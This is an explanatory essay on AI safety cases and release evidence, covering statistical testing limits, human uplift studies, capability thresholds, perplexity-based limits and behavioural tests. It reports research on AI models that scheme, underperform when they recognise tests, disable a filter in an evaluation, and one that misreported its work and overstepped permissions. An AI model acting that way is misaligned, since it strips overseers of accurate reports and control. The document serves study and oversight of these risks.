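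Two 2024 papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues, proposed safety cases for frontier AI, and most later work builds on them. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues object that many failures do harm well below that threshold, and ask who decides whether a fault counts as a hazard before it has killed thousands. The UK's AI Security Institute also made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

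*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. Evidence is material that establishes facts people can trust, such as test results or data from real use. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

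Suppose a lab wants to give 200 hospitals hosted access to a model, and claims that this will not enable anyone to break into computer networks who could not do so already. Its evidence is that the model failed all 50 tasks in a test of hacking skill. To get from that result to the claim, the lab needs several further statements:

- The 50 tasks cover the skills that a real attack requires.
- The testers got the best performance the model can give.
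- Hospital users will have no tools that the testers lacked.
- The model was not underperforming on purpose.

Each of these is a smaller claim and needs its own evidence. The choice of tasks also matters, because the lab has better grounds for its claim if the model fails at easy steps that every attack requires than if it fails only at complete attacks, which it might have completed with a little human help. Once the lab has written this out, a reviewer who disagrees can point to the statement they doubt. Feakins and colleagues found that an early template for cyberattacks rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

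Lee and colleagues explain why the format is harder to use for AI than for an aircraft control system. Aircraft engineers build to a specification, list the ways each part can fail, and expect the same input to produce the same output. AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and its behaviour changes with the wording of a request, with fine-tuning and with the tools around it. Often there is no correct answer to test against, so evaluators compare the model with the people or software it would replace. Marginal risk uses the same reasoning, which is weak because usually nobody certified the people or the older software either.

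Models also change, and a company that hosts one may update it without telling the companies that build products on it. A safety case should therefore name the exact version of the model, the tools it can use and the people who may use it, and it should lapse when any of these changes. This is hard to do for an open-weight release, because the lab cannot list the versions that other people will make.

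### How safety cases go wrong

Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when people write it to satisfy a procedure after they have made the decision. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk this because they start too late. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes the model is safe. By contrast, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one step. For an AI model, such decisions might include removing material about weapons from the training data, or rejecting an architecture whose reasoning people cannot follow. An international lab that trains its own models could start its safety case before training begins. A regulator who first sees a model when it is finished has to reconstruct those decisions from the developer's records.

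Even a careful case can include untested assumptions. Feakins and colleagues sketch one, meant only as a basic illustration, whose top-level claim is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They support the claim by examining two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend. In a real case, the claim would follow only if nothing else could cause a catastrophe, and no test could establish that. The lab would do better to claim that it has dealt with these two dangers and to list those it has not examined.

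The people who write a safety case usually want the release to go ahead, and they also choose the tests. A filter that fails on average once in every 1,000 attempts has a 61% chance of getting through a test of 500 attempts without a failure. If the lab runs three such tests with slightly different wording, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it can report truthfully while leaving out the others. To prevent this, the lab can register its tests and passing score in advance and publish every run.

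Some researchers doubt that safety cases are worth keeping. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that they have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both positions are compatible with requiring the team to write down the dangers and the tests before it knows whether the conclusion will be favourable.

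Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally a replacement for safety cases. These don't seem strong reasons to do without someone arguing against the safety case when the people who write it have so much at stake. OpenAI now has someone do this for its training runs. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond.

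### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof would remove much of this dependence on judgement, and AI has made proofs far easier to write. Models that can produce millions of lines of checked mathematics can also produce long proofs about software, so the main difficulty now is finding a statement worth proving.

A formal proof about a machine starts from descriptions of what the machine must do (the specification), how it works, and what its surroundings are like. It shows that the machine always meets the specification if the other two descriptions are accurate. For example, for a small AI controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, engineers can specify that the grid's frequency must stay within certain limits, describe the generators with equations, and assume that no more than two power stations fail at once. A proof then covers every situation that fits the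 assumptions, including billions that nobody has tested, but it doesn't cover three stations failing at once.

Engineers can also prove properties of a component that surrounds a model. For example, if a small program decides which files the model may open, a proof could show that no request from the model will open a file outside the permitted list, as long as the hardware and operating system behave as described. That would be good evidence for one part of a claim about safeguards.

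A general-purpose model is much harder to verify. The specification would need a mathematical definition of what it means for an answer to help someone build a weapon, and nobody knows how to write one, because that depends on what the person already knows and what else they can find. The model itself is also hard to describe, since it consists of an enormous collection of numbers that nobody designed individually. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with such networks, given that engineers have long questioned how practical the methods are for more modest software. Easier proof-writing may weaken this second objection, but it doesn't supply the missing definition.

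Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned a £59 million programme that largely avoids this problem. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) describes "a secure production facility where frontier AI capabilities remain contained" while people use them to build narrower AI applications. Those applications, mainly for critical infrastructure, would have mathematical guarantees of safety "in their contexts of use". Some teams would create a language for describing systems and writing specifications and proofs, and others would build tools for it. A new non-profit would receive £18 million to adapt frontier AI to the work. The programme was to deliver finished products or pilot deployments in two to four areas by the end of 2027.

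This is a version of results-only sharing in which the results are small AI systems. The guarantee would apply to the application, in the surroundings its designers described. It would not apply to the frontier model that helped write the application and, as with the Lean proofs, it wouldn't need to. A lab could release many more useful things this way without releasing the model, but it would learn little about whether the model should be released. ARIA relied on people for that decision, and required the non-profit to have a diverse board whose sole mission was to make sure that decisions about development and release served society at large.

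### What ten thousand clean trials can show

Where no proof is available, a lab has to rely on trials, and clean trials establish less than they seem to. Suppose testers make n attempts to get forbidden help from a model and its safeguards stop every one. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of a completely clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that probability to 5%:

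(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Successes this would allow per million attempts |
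|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 10,000 attempts without a success, the lab cannot exclude a rate of 300 successes per million. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the lab cannot tell from these trials. A single success among the 10,000 would raise that upper bound to about 470 per million. Whether 300 per million is acceptable depends on what the attacker gets. A service with a million users could tolerate 300 rude answers, but not 300 sets of working instructions for a pathogen.

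Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designers to show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 30,000 years of reactor operation without a meltdown. Designers instead combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies into an estimate for the whole plant.

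AI labs can try the same with layers of safeguards, but the calculation is less reliable. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their failures were unrelated. But a request disguised well enough to get past one filter has a good chance of getting past the other, especially if the lab trained both on similar examples. The best published rates for behaviour are also far from nuclear standards. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that reduced a model's risk of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%, which could still mean nearly 10,000 cases in a million.

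Attackers who adapt cause a more basic problem, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt. Once they find a method that works, they can tell others, and everyone's chance of success may go from almost zero to almost one overnight. Scher and colleagues describe it as relatively easy to craft inputs that get current models to produce what their developers try to prevent. A model might block 10,000 attempts from a standard list, which would only show how well it resists that list, and then fail on the first attempt by someone with a new idea.

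Models can also break the assumption. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that some can tell when they are being tested, and may deliberately do badly or hide what they would do in normal use. More trials of the same kind would not help with such a model, because they would all sample its behaviour under test.

For safeguards against attackers, the lab should therefore state its claim in terms of the attackers' effort, as the table of four claims does by specifying twenty specialists and one month. That claim still covers only those specialists, and a more skilled or more patient group might succeed. The rule of three remains useful for accidents, such as how often a model deletes the wrong file during ordinary work, as long as the trials resemble that work.

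### Who has to prove it, and what refusal costs

Evidence like this will often leave the people deciding unsure, and the outcome will then depend on who has the burden of proof. Hastings-Woodhouse, who considers how the US government might run a single AGI project, places it on the technical team, which would have to present a safety case to a board before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions. Without a safety case the project would not proceed, even if only because nobody yet knew how to make one. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025 are not yet possible, and concludes that pauses are likely.

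The lab is the obvious party to bear the burden of proof for a decision to release. It has the model, the training records and the hardware for testing, while outsiders cannot prove that a model is dangerous without access to it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the superintelligence statement, defended it on similar grounds, calling it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction.

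A strict burden of proof also means labs will sometimes withhold models that would have done no harm. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a "safety tax", because safer systems may take longer to develop and be less capable, which puts a careful lab at a disadvantage unless its competitors face the same restrictions. The people who lose from a mistaken refusal are hard to identify. They might include patients whose doctors could have used the model for a diagnosis, or companies that could have found flaws in their software before criminals did. Sharing results reduces these losses, but the lab will not think of every question outsiders would have asked.

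A rough calculation can help a lab choose between releasing a model now and testing it for longer. Suppose another month of testing would lead to 1,000 deaths that the model's users would have prevented, and a mistaken release would lead to a million. The extra month is worthwhile if the tests reduce the chance of a mistaken release by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the lab has run the same tests for half a year and learned nothing new in the last three months, another month probably isn't worthwhile, and the lab should either release the model or find better tests.

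The calculation is less helpful when the possible loss is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that an ordinary risk assessment combines probability with severity, so even a negligible chance of extinction would seem to outweigh everything else. They turn to a principle from British safety regulation, which requires the person responsible to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and lets them accept what remains once the cost of reducing it further would grossly exceed the benefit. But if even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth an enormous amount, hardly any cost is excessive, so somebody still has to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project's board do this, and the board might set a stricter limit for an irreversible loss of control than for other dangers.

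The burden should also vary with the form of access. A three-month trial with fifty vetted hospitals requires a reasonable safety case and a tested way to end the trial. To publish weights, a lab would need a safety case that still holds when people alter the model with tools not yet invented. If the lab refuses either request, it should state in writing which of the four claims it could not support, what evidence would change its answer, and when it will reconsider.

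## Evidence of what the model can do

Reviewers can't test every possible request, so they must estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities from narrower tests. A reviewer names a harm, finds the step that stops most people from causing it, and tests whether the model helps with that step. Testers then try to get the model's best performance, compare how people do with and without the model, and leave a margin for later improvements.

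### From a feared harm to a test

"Help with biological weapons" is too vague to test. A testable description specifies a person, their resources and an outcome. For example, the person could be a biology graduate who has never grown a virus, has a rented laboratory and six months, and wants to produce something that could start an epidemic. The choice of person matters a great deal because a model that explains virology adds little to the danger from a state weapons programme, which already employs virologists, but might bring the graduate much closer to that outcome.

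The reviewer then looks for the bottleneck, the point at which most such people fail today. If the instructions are already in libraries, a model that recites them changes little. But if the graduate is failing because the cells keep dying and no published protocol explains why, a model that can diagnose the problem removes the obstacle. In an attack on a computer network, the bottleneck may be finding a flaw that nobody has noticed, or getting from the first compromised machine to the target. Textbook questions don't measure whether a model can help someone past these bottlenecks.

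A model's first attempt at a test is weak evidence of its limits. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, and the simplest form is to try again. A model that completes a hacking task in only 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of completing it at least once in 50. An attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in worked can run all 50. A graduate running experiments can't, because each failure takes days or weeks, so a reviewer should count repeated attempts differently for hacking than for harms that require experiments.

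Testers also supply tools, such as a web browser or software for analysing DNA, and hints, which can greatly change the results. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a task in which a model had to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambled the word, and the model had to notice this and edit the filter's list. In the easy version, the instructions described the filter and gave the list's location. In the hard version they did neither, and even very capable models often scored zero because they never checked whether their output had been altered. A reviewer who saw only the hard version might conclude that the models couldn't disable a filter, although they could once they were told about it.

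Further training can improve a model's performance more than hints do. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 149 respectively on a general measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A reviewer who had tested GPT-4o thoroughly would therefore have learned little about what OpenAI could build about a year later on pretraining of the same quality. Testers can approximate some of the effect of further training by fine-tuning the model on tasks like those in the test. This matters most when the lab is considering publishing the weights.

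### People with and without the model

A model that answers every question correctly may still not help someone do laboratory work. A human uplift study measures that help directly. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare how many people in each group succeed.

In early 2026, the research organisation Active Site published a large study of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the technique of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly chose which participants could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. It registered its plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without. The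 group with models did better in four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

These results were reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Only four or five people in each group finished, too few for a reliable comparison. When the team pooled the tasks, it estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a model slightly lowering a novice's chances or more than doubling them. The upper end of that interval matters most for a decision about release.

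A larger trial would reduce the uncertainty, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the team would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had. Small gains can also multiply. If a project has five steps and a model makes each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes about five times as likely to succeed, provided that the steps are independent and none was already nearly certain to succeed. This effect doesn't appear in the completion figures, but so few people finished that it would have been hard to detect.

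The models in the study were also outdated by the time it appeared, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger ones. Its result does not set an upper limit on what the newer models can do. A lab that relies on such a trial needs to explain why the finding still holds for the model it wants to release and for the people who would get access to it. For example, a finding about novices may not hold for a team with one trained virologist.

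### Setting a threshold, and a warning below it

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a lab refuses release or requires more protection. It should be based on how much harm people will accept. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success with existing tools. On average, one attack would succeed each century. If governments will tolerate one every fifty years, the model must not more than double an attacker's chances. Active Site's trial could not have shown that its models met that standard, because the interval around its estimate extends past a doubling. Nobody knows the real number of attackers or their chances, so any such threshold involves a lot of guesswork, but writing the guesses down lets other people challenge them.

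Companies' published frameworks have been less specific. Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed them in September 2025 and found that only xAI had named the tests it would use for dangerous capabilities, and that xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response. Anthropic had not yet defined the capabilities for its next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years.

A lab that discovers a dangerous ability only when the model reaches the threshold has no time to prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a substantial buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would stop development or deployment. The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how long the lab takes to react. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, cites a frontier trend of 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general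 score of model ability. At that rate, a lab that tests every three months and needs six more to build safeguards should set its warning level about 12 points below the threshold. This is only a starting point, because a particular dangerous ability may grow faster or slower than general ability.

The lab also has to decide what to measure at the lower level. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) describes six possible future capabilities that might deserve preparation and commitments in advance. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) breaks such capabilities into the skills that a dangerous action requires, which it arranges on a gradient from basic abilities to the "red lines" of unacceptable risk. The paper behind this scheme, Pistillo and Stix's *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), proposes that developers share these findings before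 deployment. Apollo would have developers tell government safety institutes as soon as they detect a precursor, and keep the information more secret the closer the precursor is to a red line.

A model that lacks a skill can't do anything that requires it, but a test may not detect the skill in time. Five months later, Apollo reported on a set of its own early-warning tests. In May 2024 it had written tests of reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know, two supposed precursors to scheming. That December it published tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with its developers' or users' wishes. Apollo then ran 22 models 100 times on every test and asked whether the precursor scores would have given a useful warning.

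Tests for the supposed precursors of scheming mostly would not have given reliable warning of it. The easy versions had some predictive value, but the hard versions had none or were misleading. Apollo looked for pairs of thresholds that would support a rule such as "no model below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". The rules that held for nearly every model were often trivial, because hardly any model could have broken them. The hard precursor tests were often harder than the scheming tests, so a warning based on them would have come late or not at all. Apollo called this reliability clearly insufficient for high stakes.

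The exercise was small, and Apollo warns that its scheming tests mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. A precursor in biology or hacking might be easier to choose well. But Apollo found little predictive power even with hindsight, which a lab setting a threshold today lacks. Apollo advises measuring the dangerous ability itself wherever possible. A lab that must use a precursor should at least check it against older models, as Apollo did, before relying on it for a release decision.

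### Low scores and lost tests

Once every model does well on a test, a lab can no longer use it to show that a model lacks an ability. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse described FrontierMath as the toughest mathematics benchmark in the world. OpenAI's o1 had scored 2% on it and o3 had scored 25%. A year later, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated. Tests of dangerous capabilities may become saturated too. A high score on such a test doesn't establish that the model can help carry out an attack, since the questions may not cover the step that limits an attacker. But the lab loses its simplest argument for release and needs harder tests or studies with people, which it should have ready before the old test is saturated.

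Low scores also don't show that a model lacks an ability if it recognises that it is being tested and holds back. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures on this recognition from the system cards that companies publish with their models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of test runs, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 33.8% of samples from Claude Fable 5.2 included statements of such awareness.

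Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to tell whether it has recognized a test. Iyer also cites results from Claude Opus 4.6's system card and testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In the same comparison, the rate at which models identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A reviewer therefore can't treat a model's silence about a test as a sign that it took the test for real work, though none of these figures measures how often a model fails on purpose.

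Testers can respond by training the model further, rewarding it for doing its best on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already. In May 2026 Apollo also called for evaluators to have deeper "white-box" access, which covers the model's internal workings as well as its answers, because a model that recognizes tests can undermine the usual methods.

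Outside testers often have neither that access nor much time. Under a US executive order, government testers may get certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A month is long enough for sets of questions and automated hacking exercises, but not for a trial like Active Site's, which took most of a summer. The deadline therefore pushes testers towards the quicker methods, even when a study with people would give better evidence of the danger.

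A report from outside testers should include the hours they spent, the tools they had, whether they could fine-tune the model, and whether its safeguards were switched off. It should plot the best score against the effort spent. If the score was still climbing in the final week, the testers haven't found the model's limit, and the lab shouldn't present their last result as that limit. A score that stayed flat while several skilled people tried new approaches is much better evidence of a limit, although a new approach may still raise it later.

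### Does understanding a model mean predicting it?

For a short hosted trial, it may be enough to measure the finished model, even if the lab predicted nothing about it beforehand. Prediction matters more when the decision covers things nobody has measured, such as an ability for which no test exists, or what outsiders will get published weights to do after two more years of better training methods. A lab whose models have repeatedly surprised it has little reason to trust its estimate of what testing missed.

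Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The best-known public case is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. Before training finished, it also registered predictions of how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems sorted by difficulty. Most of these predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report also describes a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

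Forecasts of particular dangers are much rarer, and the closest thing to a published check of one is Apollo's study of its early-warning tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next improvements in pretraining to bring further transformative capabilities, but wrote in November 2026, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He added that developers may not be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws arrived about seven months ahead of trend, which gives some idea of how large a surprise can be.

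A lab could make its understanding testable by recording predictions before each training run. For every dangerous-capability test, it would give an expected score and a range that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result. It would deposit these predictions with an outside body, train the model, run the tests and publish the predictions alongside the results. If the lab made 40 predictions and its ranges were accurate, about four results should fall outside them. If the results were also independent, ten or more would fall outside only about once in 200 times, so a reviewer who saw that many could conclude that the lab was overconfident. In practice, one unexpectedly strong model might beat many predictions at once, so a reviewer would want records from several training runs.

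The lab could cheat by giving ranges so wide that nothing falls outside them, but a range from 5% to 95% on a test of weapons knowledge would show that the lab doesn't know what it is building. Errors should count for more when the model scores above the forecast. If a lab's models have scored 15 points above its forecasts in three runs out of four, its margin for later improvements should be at least 15 points. Good forecasting would show that the lab has some basis for its margins, but not that a model is safe, since a lab might correctly predict that its next model will be dangerous.

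### One number for every lab

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model has learned to predict a very large body of data. The paper argues that this ability is the main driver of progress in AI.

The calculation, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate", starts from tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative natural logarithm of that number. The average over the whole text is the log-perplexity, which is also the pretraining loss. With invented probabilities for two models, the sum looks like this:

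| Token to predict | Weaker model's probability | Negative log | Stronger model's probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| like | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| chocolate | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 1.01 | | 0.77 |

Perplexity is e raised to that average, about 2.75 for the weaker model and 2.15 for the stronger. The stronger model's uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice between 2.15 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

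These averages happen to be close to real ones. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

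A limit of this kind has several advantages for a reviewer. The lab can measure perplexity on any text the model hasn't seen, models are not about to reach the test's ceiling, and a model can't pass by memorising a list of dangerous questions. It has also stayed more useful than limits on computing power. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, and many used far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki.

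Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but objected that perplexity does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability measure and o1 scored 142.5, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first. OpenAI's own chart supports the objection. Mowshowitz points out that it puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, despite almost three years of progress between them. Pretraining began to improve markedly again only with GPT-5.3.

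Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the ratio would transfer neatly, particularly if companies under a cap put all their effort into other methods. Kaplan expects companies to do this and thinks it would make things worse, because reinforcement learning brings a greater risk of models behaving in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

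Kaplan's other objection is that a lab could make its model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model trained never to write the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token that contains one. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, the model's perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it, however capable the model is. An auditor would spot this at once, but subtler versions might pass. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out anything the company had hidden.

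Companies can also honestly report losses that aren't comparable, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models each give the next word a probability of 0.01. If the first company treats the word as one token, its model's loss is 4.6. If the second splits it into two tokens and its model gives each a probability of 0.1, the average loss per token is 2.3, and the second model looks twice as good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily produce a shared set of texts.

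Even when honest labs measure perplexity on the same text, the more accurate model doesn't always score better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this, and the reason is that perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. Take four questions with two possible answers each. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all four right, with an average loss of 0.51. Another gives the right answer 0.99 on three questions and 0.4 on the last. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.24, so its perplexity is lower. A small difference in perplexity between two models therefore doesn't show which would be more useful to an attacker.

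Most of the disagreement is about what else a limit should include. Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances beyond pretraining and is hard to connect to tests anyone can act on. Kaplan would track perplexity alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues criticise the proposal at length, but would still like companies to adopt a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

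For a decision about release, perplexity is most useful as a trigger for testing. Companies already use a similar trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that their frameworks called for new evaluations whenever effective compute grew by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently it is used. A fall in perplexity could also prompt new evaluations, with new predictions recorded first. A high perplexity shouldn't excuse a lab from testing, because that rule would have excused o3. The reviewer can't learn from perplexity whether the graduate in the rented laboratory can now keep the cells alive.

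## Evidence of how the model will behave

Capability tests measure the most a model can do when skilled people try to draw out its abilities. A release decision also depends on what the model tends to do in ordinary use. Two models that can delete a company's customer records would get the same score on a capability test, even if one did so only on request and the other also did so in one routine job out of several thousand because the records were in the way.

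A single success shows that a model can do something, but how often the model does it depends on the situations people put it in. If testers change the instructions, the tools or the length of the task, the same model may misbehave ten times as often. A reviewer therefore needs to know the situations in which a rate of misbehavior was measured before using it to predict how the model will behave at a hospital or ministry that wants access.

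An alignment assessment examines whether a model does what its developers and users intend, and how it goes wrong when it doesn't. Developers use behavioural tests, records of the model's work inside the company, and studies of its internals and of how training shaped it. A lab that shares only a model's results also needs an assessment, because its own staff give the model tools and long tasks. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by a model as a risk both during internal development and after release. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

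### Behavioural tests and the model OpenAI shelved

In a behavioural test, the developer invents a situation, lets the model act in it and scores what it does. For example, the developer might ask an agent to repair a program, deny it permission to open a file it needs, and then compare its report of the work with the log of its actions. The developer can run the same test thousands of times on every new version, so these tests are good for checking whether a model is better or worse than the one before.

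OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 inside ChatGPT and Codex, with its predecessors. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Jain wanted models to be safe inside the company as well as in users' hands. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

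Exceeding permissions and misreporting it are worse together, because users can't correct an overreach they don't know about. If a model exceeds its permissions in one task in 1,000 and misreports one in ten of those cases, users face one hidden overreach in 10,000 tasks. If both rates double, hidden overreach becomes four times as common.

The cancellation also illustrates why a safety case should lapse when the model changes, even if the new version is more capable. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible but incomplete check. If each version may be as deceptive as the last, a fault that was there from the start never blocks a release, and deception can grow over several versions if each increase is too small to measure. Reviewers should also ask for an absolute limit, and for the tests, rates and number of runs behind a phrase such as "higher levels of deception".

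Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's evaluations found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions but harder to monitor through its reasoning, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

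### Models that side with their grader

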